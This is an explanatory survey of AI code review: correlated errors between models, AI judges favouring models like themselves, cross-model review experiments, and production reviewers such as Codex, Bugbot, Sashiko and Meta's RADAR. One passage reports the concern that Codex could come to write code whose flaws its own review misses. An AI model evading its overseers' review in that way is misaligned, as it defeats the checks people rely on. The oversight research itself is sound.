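f_both = f₁f₂ + ρ√[f₁(1 − f₁) · f₂(1 − f₂)]

Here ρ is the correlation between the reviewers' misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The table pairs a first reviewer that misses 10% of defects with four hypothetical partners. Gorbett and colleagues measured the two average correlations used in the table, 0.36 for models from the same family (related models from one developer) and 0.26 for models from different families.

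| Second reviewer | Its false acceptance rate | Correlation (ρ) | Defects that both miss, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family, equally good | 10% | 0.36 | 42 |
| Different family, equally good | 10% | 0.26 | 33 |
| Different family, weaker | 20% | 0.26 | 51 |
| Same family, stronger | 5% | 0.36 | 29 |

A reviewer from a different model family than the coding agent is better than an equally capable one from the agent's own family. But a weaker reviewer from a different family is worse than either, and a stronger reviewer from the agent's own family is better than all three.

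If either reviewer can block a change, two reviewers with unrelated errors also reject more correct code than two that make the same mistakes.

### Whether different developers' models make different mistakes

Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models from five families judge whether statements were true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between them, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the models' judgements, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, though the correlation again fell. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they were related. These figures come from simple classifiers that read a model's judgement from its internal activity, so written verdicts on code could behave differently.

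Models also tend to choose the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs did. Agreement also rose by about 5 points for each standard deviation increase in one model's accuracy. In a second set of 349 models, sharing a company had the larger effect, adding about 7 points, while the same increase in accuracy added between 1 and 2.

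Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. The grader overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer correct whenever it had given the same one. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. A weak reviewer may reject good code for the same reason.

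*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges favor models that make mistakes similar to their own. Nine judges marked written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. All nine judges favored models with similar mistakes, even after adjustment for accuracy. A separate comparison of 130 models found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If that trend continues, choosing a reviewer from another company will help less as models improve.

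Both studies used models that are now old, but *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even stronger agreement. When models answered a legal question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Multiple-choice questions may exaggerate the problem, since every model can choose the same plausible wrong option, while a program can fail in many ways. But a reviewer that only accepts or rejects can be wrong about a defective patch only by accepting it. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) also provides some evidence from code, reporting that programs written by language models often share the same underlying faults.

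A panel of judges is less useful when its members make the same errors. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is equivalent to roughly n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, making the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The best single judge did about as well as the panel on one dataset and better on two others. The study treated the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer, but those people often disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may have been reasonable answers.

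In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 judge configurations checked product labels. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but it still beat every individual judge. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt for a model already on the panel.

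In Mahmud's experiment on circuit designs, a majority vote of three models from different providers was right 97.4% of the time, the same as the best single model. Asking one model five times did not help, because 93% to 94% of the designs received the same verdict every time.

### Four pairings of writer and reviewer

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test on code. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, then each reviewed its own programs and the other model's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run anything. It had to return either the unchanged draft or a complete revised program, which was then checked with hidden tests. A "fix" turns a failing draft into a passing program, and a "regression" does the opposite.

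| Written by | Reviewed by | Passed before review | Passed after review | Fixes | Regressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |

Both gains and the loss were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, though the loss only narrowly (p = 0.046). Xiang and colleagues advise using Claude to review GPT-5.5's work and not the other way round.

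That advice is about two particular models, but pooling the rows shows the effect of using a different model as the reviewer. The two same-model pairings ended with 204 passing programs out of 232, and the two cross-model pairings with 200. Each model appears once as writer and once as reviewer in both totals, so the gap between them can't come from one model being better overall. Grouped by reviewer instead, the totals were 210 passes for Claude and 194 for GPT-5.5. On these problems, it mattered which model reviewed the program, but using a different model from the writer brought no net benefit.

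Cross-model reviewers made 29 fixes and broke 18 working programs, while same-model reviewers made 24 fixes and broke nine. Cross-model reviewers therefore seem more willing to change code than better at finding bugs. But the numbers are small, and 13 of the 18 broken programs came from a single model pairing.

GPT-5.5 may have broken so many of Claude's programs because it could not solve those problems itself. On at least 23 problems, Claude's draft passed and GPT-5.5's failed. In one regression, GPT-5.5 replaced a correct method of finding a moving median with one that failed the tests. Xiang and colleagues had the impression from a few such cases that harmful reviews rewrote the program while helpful ones repaired a detail, but they did not count rewrites.

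The instructions probably made this worse, because a reviewer that must return a whole program never has to decide first whether the draft needs changing. At least one of Claude's fixes only removed formatting marks that had stopped the test program from reading the code, which didn't require reviewing the logic. Claude also had only ten failing drafts to improve, while GPT-5.5 had 33, so their possible gains were very unequal. Xiang and colleagues say their design can't fully separate the effect of which model reviews which from the effect of this gap.

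Review by the stronger model was also poor value for money here. A GPT-5.5 draft with a Claude review cost $0.44 per problem and passed 89.7% of the time, while Claude working alone cost $0.23 and passed 91.4% of the time.

There is much less evidence from real repositories. *Autonomous Code Review* (Shakhabov, 2026) had newer OpenAI and Anthropic models review each other's patches for 12 GitHub issues. Across 40 completed runs, the same four patches passed the hidden tests before and after review. For nine of the issues, the models received only the title, and none of those patches passed, so better reviewing might not have helped. The study also had no same-model review for comparison.

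### One outside review or two

*When Does a Second Model Help?* reuses Song's 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote and which contain 150 planted errors. It adds reviews by GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the main comparison, every reviewer saw only the finished work, in a new session.

| Reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
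| One by Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 of 150 (37.3%) |
| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Two by Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| One by each model | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| Two by GPT-5.4, on 29 of the items | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| One by each model, on the same 29 items | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 14 percentage points more of the errors than two Claude reviews, a statistically significant difference. They found about 4 points more than two GPT-5.4 reviews, with an interval from −2 to +10. A team might therefore do nearly as well by using the outside model, GPT-5.4, for both reviews.

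GPT-5.4 alone found as many errors as two Claude reviews together, which suggests that its ability explains much of the mixed pair's advantage. But using a different model seems to have helped too. Roughly three-quarters of the errors the second Claude review found were already in the first, compared with 35 of the 64 errors GPT-5.4 found (55%). The two models' findings still overlapped more than chance would predict. If their findings had been independent, they would have found about 96 errors together instead of 85.

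The 56.7% comes from one of the most favorable combinations of runs. Claude's three runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the table uses the best run. Across all combinations, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and Claude pairs found 30.0% to 42.7%.

Song excluded the unverified same-session run and 14 failed calls to outside models. Most of that run's findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. These exclusions didn't affect the comparison between 56.7% and 42.7%. However, the remaining Claude reviews survive only as transcribed summaries without the raw output, so nobody can check them fully.

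The scoring may have favored GPT-5.4. A program matched each finding to the planted errors partly by keywords, and the error descriptions were in Korean. Of the 30 Claude reviews in the first run, 20 were in English, while most of the other reviews were in Korean. The program could also give credit for naming the right line without identifying the error, and Song did not check its matches by hand. GPT-5.4 ran inside an agent that could read files from its working directory, and Song has no record of which directory that was.

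On the ten programs alone, Claude scored a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 with the same prompt (40.7% against 29.8%). When GPT-5.4 could also see the original request, its F1 rose to 37.2%. It then found slightly more of the planted errors than Claude (40.0% against 36.7%) but raised more complaints that matched none of them. On the technical documents, all six outside setups beat all four Claude setups. Song did not test these differences for significance, but they are a reason not to apply the overall 56.7% to code.

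Song looked for the same advantage in older public data, in which models had checked 900 answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. Mixed pairs found only 0.5 percentage points more of the errors (interval −1.2 to +2.2). Wherever mixing changed the share of errors found, false alarms changed in the same direction, as would happen if the new partner were just stricter or more lenient.

### Difference, ability or a fresh look

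Lu and colleagues offer evidence that a different model makes a better reviewer. Their full study covered 37 models and nine sets of problems in logic, mathematics and factual knowledge, but no code. Verifier gain, the improvement that retrying until the verifier accepts an answer can bring, was largest when solver and verifier came from different families, smaller within a family, and smallest when a model checked itself. Better solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and from models in their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Verifiers also accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose answers more closely resembled their own.

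The three groups contain different solvers, which weakens the comparison of gains because verifier gain depends on how often the solver is right. An evaluator that wrongly rejects 5% of correct work and wrongly accepts 45% of defective work has a gain of 18 points if half of the submissions are correct, but only 5 points if 90% are. When a strong model checks its own work, the solver is also strong, which leaves little room for gain. False acceptance rates don't depend on the solver's accuracy in this way, although a strong model's few mistakes may be hard for any evaluator to spot. That objection applies less to Pombal and colleagues' comparison on jointly failed tests, in which GPT-5 was far more lenient with its own programs than with Claude's.

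If a reviewer's ability matters more than its being a different model, weak outside models should make poor reviewers, and so far they have. As a reviewer, GPT-5.5 made Claude's programs worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest of Song's outside reviewers, had F1 scores between 24.0% and 27.0%, compared with 28.6% for Claude reviewing its own work in a new session. In Mahmud's experiment, the best single reviewer did as well as a panel, and the twelve models differed greatly in how much correct code they rejected. In Gorbett and colleagues' study, switching to a different model family changed the rate of joint misses by only about a point. However, it is easy to reason in a circle by calling a reviewer able because its reviews turned out well. Song ranked the outside models according to their developers' marketing, not by a separate test of how well they review.

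A fresh context might account for most of the gain that people credit to a second model. GPT-5.5's reviews of its own drafts, made in separate calls, led to 15 additional passes, compared with 21 from Claude's reviews, so over 70% of the benefit was available without a second model. Khullar and colleagues found that a new conversation almost eliminated self-attribution bias. In Song's experiment, no outside reviewer had a significantly higher F1 score than Claude in a new session.

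None of this shows that the fresh session itself helped. Xiang and colleagues did not compare it with a review in the original session, so GPT-5.5 may have improved just because it spent more time on each problem. It took 39 seconds to write a draft and 68 seconds in total with its own review, while Claude took 86 seconds for the draft alone. Claude gained nothing from a fresh review, perhaps because it had already checked its work while writing. Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, which gained almost nothing from checking themselves, had used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% and 73% of their original solutions, compared with 1% to 2% for older models that gained more.

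*From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) reports a small test in which Claude reviewed its own patches with the earlier conversation still in its context. It had solved 33 of 44 SWE-bench Verified tasks before the review and 32 afterwards. The old context may not explain the lack of improvement, because Claude's reviews in a fresh context didn't help in Xiang and colleagues' experiment either.

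The three explanations are compatible, but the evidence for ability is currently the strongest. A team choosing between two reviewers would be sensible to start with the one that makes fewer errors on the team's code. If the two are about equally good, the team could choose the one whose developer is different from the coding agent's.

### An experiment that could separate them

A better experiment would have two models, A and B, write code for the same tasks and each review both sets, as Xiang and colleagues did, but it would measure the reviewers' verdicts instead of the programs they rewrote. These invented false acceptance rates show how it could separate the effect of using a different model as reviewer from the effect of using a more able one.

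| | Defects in A's code | Defects in B's code |
|---|---|---|
| A reviews | 20% | 8% |
| B reviews | 22% | 18% |

In this example, the models miss an average of 19% of the defects in their own code and 15% of those in each other's, so having a different model review the code lowers the miss rate by 4 points. A misses 14% on average and B misses 20%, a 6-point difference due to A's greater ability. A is still a better reviewer of its own code than B is, because this difference in ability outweighs B's advantage of not having written the code.

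To measure the effect of context, each model would review every patch twice, once in a new session with only the task and the patch, and once with a full transcript of how the generator produced it. The generator should also review the patch a third time, within its original conversation. Comparing the generator's second and third reviews would separate the effect of the transcript's contents from the effect of seeing the patch as its own earlier turn. Every reviewer would need to see the same request.

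Several other controls would make the results easier to interpret:

- A third model's code, reviewed by both A and B, would measure their ability on work that neither of them wrote.
- A second attempt by the generator, at the same cost as a review, would show whether the money is better spent on writing.
- The reviewer should first accept or reject the patch, and propose a fix only after a rejection. This would keep false rejections separate from damage done by rewriting.
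- The defects should be natural ones, not planted ones.

Each review would also need repeating. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) tested review pipelines on eight pieces of code with planted defects, three times each. Two versions of the pipeline used identical prompts in the first round, yet one found the defect in 15 of 24 runs and the other in 20. Kwon had hoped to show that reviewers do better when they see another model family's findings. In the second round, reviewers found the defect in 18 runs with those findings and 22 without them, a gap no larger than the one between identical prompts.

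The experiment would need almost 700 defective submissions from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the 4-point effect in the table, or somewhat fewer if the two reviewers tend to miss the same ones. Xiang and colleagues had 33 from GPT-5.5 and ten from Claude.

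## What review systems in daily use show

By October 2025, OpenAI's code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. Systems in daily use produce far more verdicts than any experiment, but usually nobody knows which changes were correct. Their makers rely on later events, such as whether developers act on a comment, whether someone repairs the code, or whether the code causes an outage. Each measure detects one kind of reviewer mistake, either false alarms or missed bugs, much better than the other.

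### When a comment is worth posting

The OpenAI reviewer belongs to Codex, the company's coding agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how they trained it to explore a whole repository and run code. They deliberately let it miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They want findings with the highest expected value:

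value = P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

C_saved is the cost that the team avoids by learning of a real bug now, C_verification is the cost of having a person check the comment, and C_false alarm is the further damage that a wrong comment does. The value is positive when

P(correct) > (C_verification + C_false alarm) / (C_saved + C_false alarm)

This is the earlier cost rule with the time spent checking added. In the invented example below, checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm takes another 20.

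| Finding | Minutes saved if it is real | Minimum probability for posting it |
|---|---|---|
| Bug that would take five hours to repair after release | 300 | 9% |
| Small bug | 40 | 50% |
| Typo in a code comment | 5 | Never worth posting |

The typo isn't worth mentioning, even if the reviewer is certain of it, because checking the comment takes more time than the typo would ever waste. Trębacz and colleagues give a similar example, a typo in a personal research notebook.

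Instructions can set how strict the Codex reviewer is, anywhere from reporting only the most certain, serious faults to reporting everything it suspects. With access to the repository and the ability to run code, GPT-5 caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines. Training it specifically for review helped further.

In training, by contrast, OpenAI allows its graders to be over-sensitive. Developers don't have to check these graders' objections and don't lose trust in them, so two of the terms in the formula shrink. If checking took no time and a false alarm counted as a loss of 2 minutes instead of 20, the small bug in the table would be worth flagging at a probability of 5%. Training graders can also be given extra information about the task, which removes the need to guess what the developer wanted. Trębacz and colleagues still warn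 that a generator trained too heavily to satisfy such a grader may learn to write overly cautious or stylised code, so they train the reviewer for developers as a separate task.

### When the reviewer and the author are the same model

Codex uses the same underlying model to generate and review code. In a talk, Trębacz warns that the model could come to write code with problems that its own reviews miss.

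The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Of those comments, 46% led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests.

Trębacz and colleagues cannot directly measure whether the model evades its own review. If it did, they would expect the reviewer to raise fewer problems worth fixing in Codex's code than in people's code. They find the reviewer similarly effective on both and take this as a sign that oversight has not meaningfully weakened, though they acknowledge that the two groups of changes differ.

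The 46% can't support much of that conclusion, because it covers only the comments the reviewer made. If the model repeats its own misunderstanding in review, it posts no comment, and the 46% stays the same. Evasion would lower the 36%, but Trębacz and colleagues give no matching figure for human-written changes. Even with that figure, the comparison would be ambiguous, since a reviewer should also comment less often when the code is better.

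The gap between 46% and 53% could mean that the reviewer raises more false alarms about its own model's code, but there are other possible causes. People may give Codex less important jobs, where a minor fault isn't worth fixing. A developer who gets a serious comment on an agent's change can abandon it and start again, which might not count as acting on the comment. Agents also tend to run tests before they submit code, so the remaining problems may be more debatable.

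OpenAI's second comparison does measure missed bugs. Trębacz and colleagues took problems in OpenAI's code that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed, then counted how many GPT-5.1-Codex found again with different amounts of computation. It consistently found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in Codex-written code, and its performance on Codex-written code fell faster as computation decreased.

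Either a shared blind spot or subtler bugs could produce this result. Trębacz and colleagues suggest that Codex-written code may be harder to check, which would fit Iyengar's finding that tests miss a larger share of the wrong programs that strong models write. If another company's model showed the same gap on the same bugs, difficulty would be the more likely explanation.

The test also leaves out every bug that the earlier reviewer missed. If successive reviewers tend to miss the same bugs, the current one probably finds a smaller fraction of all bugs than of the bugs in the test. The difference could be larger when the reviewer and the model that wrote the code belong to the same family.

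### What developers do with the comments

Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses a similar measure, the *resolution rate*, to guide its work on its reviewer, Bugbot. Kaplan explains in *Building a better Bugbot* that when a developer merges a change, a language model determines which reported bugs the code's author has fixed. Cursor checked examples with the authors and found nearly all of the classifications correct. The rate rose from 52% in July 2025 to over 70% in January 2026, and Zhao reports a rate of 78.13% in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*.

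Zhao treats the unresolved comments as false positives, but some probably identify real bugs that developers postponed fixing or wrongly dismissed. Trębacz reports thinking several Codex comments were wrong and finding out only after an hour of investigation that they were right. Even the experienced engineers OpenAI hired as graders found it hard to judge comments on code they did not maintain.

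Developers can also act on a wrong comment. *False positive identification rate* (2026) is an exchange on the Linux news site LWN about an AI reviewer called Sashiko. In it, a reader named iabervon points out that a convincing false alarm could lead a developer to add a bug. Another reader, Paf, replies that in Paf's own use, Sashiko had not yet been wrong when it firmly reported a bug. If a developer did add a bug because of a false alarm from Bugbot, the resolution rate would count the harmful comment as a success.

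A resolution rate mainly measures false alarms and doesn't count missed bugs. A reviewer can raise its rate by reporting only obvious faults. Suppose one reviewer reports 10 bugs per 100 changes and developers fix 90% of them, while another reports 100 and developers fix 45%. The second has half the resolution rate but leads to five times as many fixes.

Kaplan therefore also gives the average number of bugs that Bugbot flags per run, which rose from 0.4 to 0.7. Resolved bugs per pull request rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, so the higher rate didn't come from flagging fewer bugs. Zhao's comparison with competitors used a language model to score comments in public repositories, and put GitHub Copilot at 47%, Codex at 45% and Gemini Code Assist at 31%. It doesn't give the number of bugs each tool flags, so Bugbot's lead could partly reflect a narrower choice of what to report.

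Newer figures are harder to interpret. Cursor's *Bugbot is now over 3x faster* gives an average of 0.62 bugs per review, up from 0.56. That is still below the 0.7 that Kaplan reported, perhaps because the mix of projects or the way of counting had changed. Bugbot can also write fixes now, and Cursor says developers merge over 35% of them. A ready-made fix makes a comment easier to resolve, so the resolution rate could rise without the comments becoming more accurate.

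Kaplan also describes how a change of design reversed Bugbot's bias. Cursor had to restrain the models in earlier versions to limit false alarms. When it replaced the fixed sequence of steps with an agent that chose what to investigate, the agent was too cautious about flagging problems, and Cursor had to tell it to pursue every suspicious pattern and flag more. Evidently, a prompt that makes one design suitably strict can be wrong for the next.

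Developers' reactions are a weaker measure of the same error. Over 80% of reactions to Codex's comments are positive, and Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that engineers marked less than 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect. But Cirisci, Luo and colleagues note in *Understanding Developer-Analyzer Interactions in Code Reviews* (2024) that developers rarely give feedback directly to a code-analysis tool. If engineers mark only one in every 20 wrong findings, then 1% marked incorrect would mean that 20% are wrong.

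Anthropic also reports that 54% of its pull requests now get substantive review comments, up from 16% before it introduced the reviewer. The reviewer finds something in 84% of changes over 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31% of changes under 50 lines. As with a pass rate, these figures don't show whether reviewing got better, false alarms increased or the code got worse.

Missed bugs matter more as developers come to trust a review that contains no comments. Trębacz reports that people at OpenAI have started to do so, and may assume that code is safe to release once the reviewer approves it. OpenAI reports that fewer merged changes later need bug fixes, but gives no numbers.

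### Bugs that someone fixed later

When Linux kernel developers fix a bug, they can add a "Fixes:" tag that names the earlier change that caused it. These tags make later fixes easier to count and amount to a list of defective patches that human reviewers had accepted.

Roman Gushchin and colleagues at Google used this list to test Sashiko, which reviews patches sent to the Linux kernel's mailing lists. *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (Gushchin, 2026) reports that Sashiko, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 53% of the bugs in an unfiltered set of 1,000 recent issues. Sashiko's documentation now gives 53.6%. Gushchin doubts that any reviewer could reach 100%, because some of the bugs, such as certain build failures, are very hard or impossible to see by reading the code.

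This test uses naturally occurring bugs and measures how many are missed, which can't be learned from counting the comments that developers act on. Sashiko missed 46.4% of the bugs and human reviewers missed all of them, so the documentation concludes that Sashiko is "in some sense" already above the human level. But the list included only bugs that human reviewers had missed, so the test can't show whether Sashiko is better than they are.

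The list also excludes bugs that reviewers found before merging, which may be easier to catch, and bugs that nobody has found yet, which may be harder. Sashiko could therefore catch more or less than 53.6% of all the bugs in new patches.

The score rose from the low 30s to the low 50s in a couple of months as the models, prompts and review procedure improved. Because false alarms don't affect the score, some of that rise could have come from commenting more readily, and Gushchin gives no false alarm rates that would rule this out. Gushchin calls false alarms "much harder" to measure and asks for a set of patches known to be perfect. In an email exchange with Gushchin, the kernel maintainer Lorenzo Stoakes doubted that perfect patches exist in the kernel.

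Estimates of the noise vary. The documentation puts false positives "well within 20% range", based on limited manual checks, and describes most false positives as a grey area. Stoakes judged the comments on one set of patches to be "about maybe 50/50 noise/signal", but still found them useful because they had exposed real bugs.

Part of the disagreement is about whether to measure the hit rate per review or per comment. According to *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), Andrew Morton, who wants to make Sashiko mandatory for patches to the kernel's memory management, cited a hit rate of about 60%. Stoakes objected that this was the rate per review, not per comment. For example, if every review contained three comments, and each had an independent 26% chance of being right, about 60% of reviews would identify at least one real bug.

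### Reverts and incidents

When a system merges code that no person has read, a missed bug can reach users. Companies track these missed bugs through production incidents and *reverts*, which undo merged changes.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed had one-third the revert rate of other changes and one-fiftieth the incident rate.

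However, RADAR handles only changes that are unlikely to cause trouble. It excludes changes such as those to open-source code and those that need additional reviews. A separate model scores each change for the risk of an incident, and by default a human-written change qualifies only if it is among the safest 5%. Changes from Meta's coding agent can qualify if they are among the safest 50%, provided they come from an approved set of instructions that has a strong safety record and has caused no incidents in the previous 60 days. A language model then reads the code and must be at least 8 out of 10 confident that it is safe. Some mechanical rewrites skip the language model.

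The risk score alone could account for much of the difference. Adams and colleagues give the example of flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would contain 40% of the harmful changes, so an unflagged change would be 13.5 times less likely to cause an incident than a flagged one, even before a language model reviewed it. The low incident rate is good evidence that the whole process lets few dangerous changes through. It doesn't show what share of defective changes the AI reviewer accepts, because the rate might be low on changes this safe even if the reviewer approved everything.

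The choice of denominator may also make RADAR look safer than it is. Adams and colleagues give the rates per reviewed change, but RADAR itself did not merge 38% of the changes it reviewed. Any of those changes that never went into use could not have caused an incident, so counting them lowers the rate.

Meta later relaxed the risk threshold so that the safest 50% of changes qualified instead of the safest 25%. Adams and colleagues conclude that this did not make the system less safe, but they report reverts and incidents for the whole rollout, not separately for before and after the change. They acknowledge that their comparisons do not establish causation. Meta could estimate the effect on safety much better by sending a random share of eligible changes to human reviewers and comparing the outcomes.

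Adams and colleagues add in a footnote that experts examined every incident and deemed none "to have been detected by a human reviewer". This presumably means human review would not have prevented them. If so, the experts' finding is more relevant than the comparison with riskier changes, although they were judging in hindsight.

A false acceptance shows up as a revert or an incident only if somebody notices it and considers it serious enough. Developers may repair a fault without reverting the change or declaring an incident. They may also revert a harmless change as a precaution. Neither measure counts false rejections, because RADAR sends the changes it refuses to a person, who may find nothing wrong with them.

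Anthropic's Claude Code team uses the same two measures to decide how much human review it needs. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026) say they aim for the least human review time that doesn't raise reverts or incidents. According to the developer paddo's summary of the team's figures in *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code, and from June to September merged pull requests more than doubled while the share reverted fell by more than 40%.

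The total number of reverts may still have grown. If merges had exactly doubled and the reverted share had fallen by exactly 40%, reverts would have risen by 20%. The share could also have fallen because agents were making more small, safe changes, or because the September changes had less time to cause trouble.

Needless objections can waste a lot of effort without affecting reverts or incidents. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. It also describes a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that was there before the change.

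Anthropic's Code Review left approval to people when it launched. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Claude Ship* (November 2026) describes a newer Anthropic product that reviews, fixes and approves pull requests under a team's policies. With fewer people reading the code, a team has more reason to look for missed bugs before they cause incidents.

Reviewing accepted changes again can reveal bugs that the first review missed. Every AI reviewer in the Claude Code team's process is Claude, so paddo checked their own logs for changes that a second model had reviewed after Claude passed them. The second model had found a serious bug in 29 of the 51 changes. The sample covers only one developer's changes, and another review by Claude might have found some of the same bugs, as happened when Song had Claude review the same work twice.

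## What software testing learned about independence

A second reviewer adds less if it misses the same bugs as the first. Engineers began measuring this kind of overlap in the 1980s, in programs written by people. They studied *multi-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs every version on each input, and the system uses the majority answer. If three versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are unrelated, the majority will fail on about three inputs in a million.

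Some safety-critical systems used two versions of a program and treated disagreement as an alarm. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by too much. Railway signals in the Gothenburg area turned red when two programs disagreed. This works unless both programs make the same mistake at the same moment.

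### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to the same specification without discussing it. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each student received 15 worked examples, and each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

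Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 127 inputs. Eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

The common faults turned up in programs from both universities, so a shared classroom doesn't explain the overlap. Some came from gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry. The task included deciding whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student handled only one of those cases. This made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and all 37 were among the 231. The program written by the most experienced real-time programmer in the group also shared several faults with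 other students' programs.

Voting still helped a great deal. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson report that the average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while the average group of three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed on about one. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) caution that these are averages, and that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

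Supporters of multi-version programming objected that a more disciplined development process would have removed the shared faults. Knight and Leveson reply that failures were also not independent in a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, which used a process much like the one the critics recommended. They also cite the critics' own study, in which programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, including only one identical pair, but later testing uncovered just five faults that also included an identical pair.

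Those numbers are tiny, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. Testing tends to catch mistakes that only one programmer makes. A mistake that comes naturally to several programmers probably also comes naturally to the people who write the tests, so it is more likely to survive. Similarly, when a coding agent tests its own work before submitting it, the mistakes left for its evaluator may be the ones that are hardest for a similar model to notice.

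### Why separate work can still fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown that programmers don't need to influence each other for their programs to fail together. It is enough that some inputs are harder than others. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that people might write for a task that would fail on x. Two programs picked at random both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

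P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If failures were independent, the probability of a joint failure would be just (average of θ)². The variance of θ makes joint failures more common than that, unless every input is equally difficult and the variance is zero.

Suppose half of the inputs are easy, with a failure rate of 1%, and half are hard, with a failure rate of 19%. The average program fails on 10% of inputs, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 1% of them. The true figure is (0.01² + 0.19²)/2, or 1.81%. When one program fails, the input is 95% likely to be a hard one, which raises the chance that the other program fails from 10% to 18.1%.

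With these figures, a majority vote among three programs fails on 4.7% of inputs. That is more than the 2.8% expected if the programs failed independently, but much less than the 10% for a single program. However, voting raises the failure rate on inputs that most programs fail on. If 70% of programs fail on an input, a majority vote among three will fail 78% of the time.

The same argument applies to reviewers if we replace inputs with defects and let θ be the chance that a reviewer misses a given defect. Two AI reviewers could come from different developers, share no training data and still miss the same defects because those defects are subtle. A correlation between two models' errors therefore does not by itself show that they share a blind spot. Difficulty could explain some or all of the 0.26 correlation that Gorbett and colleagues reported between models from different families.

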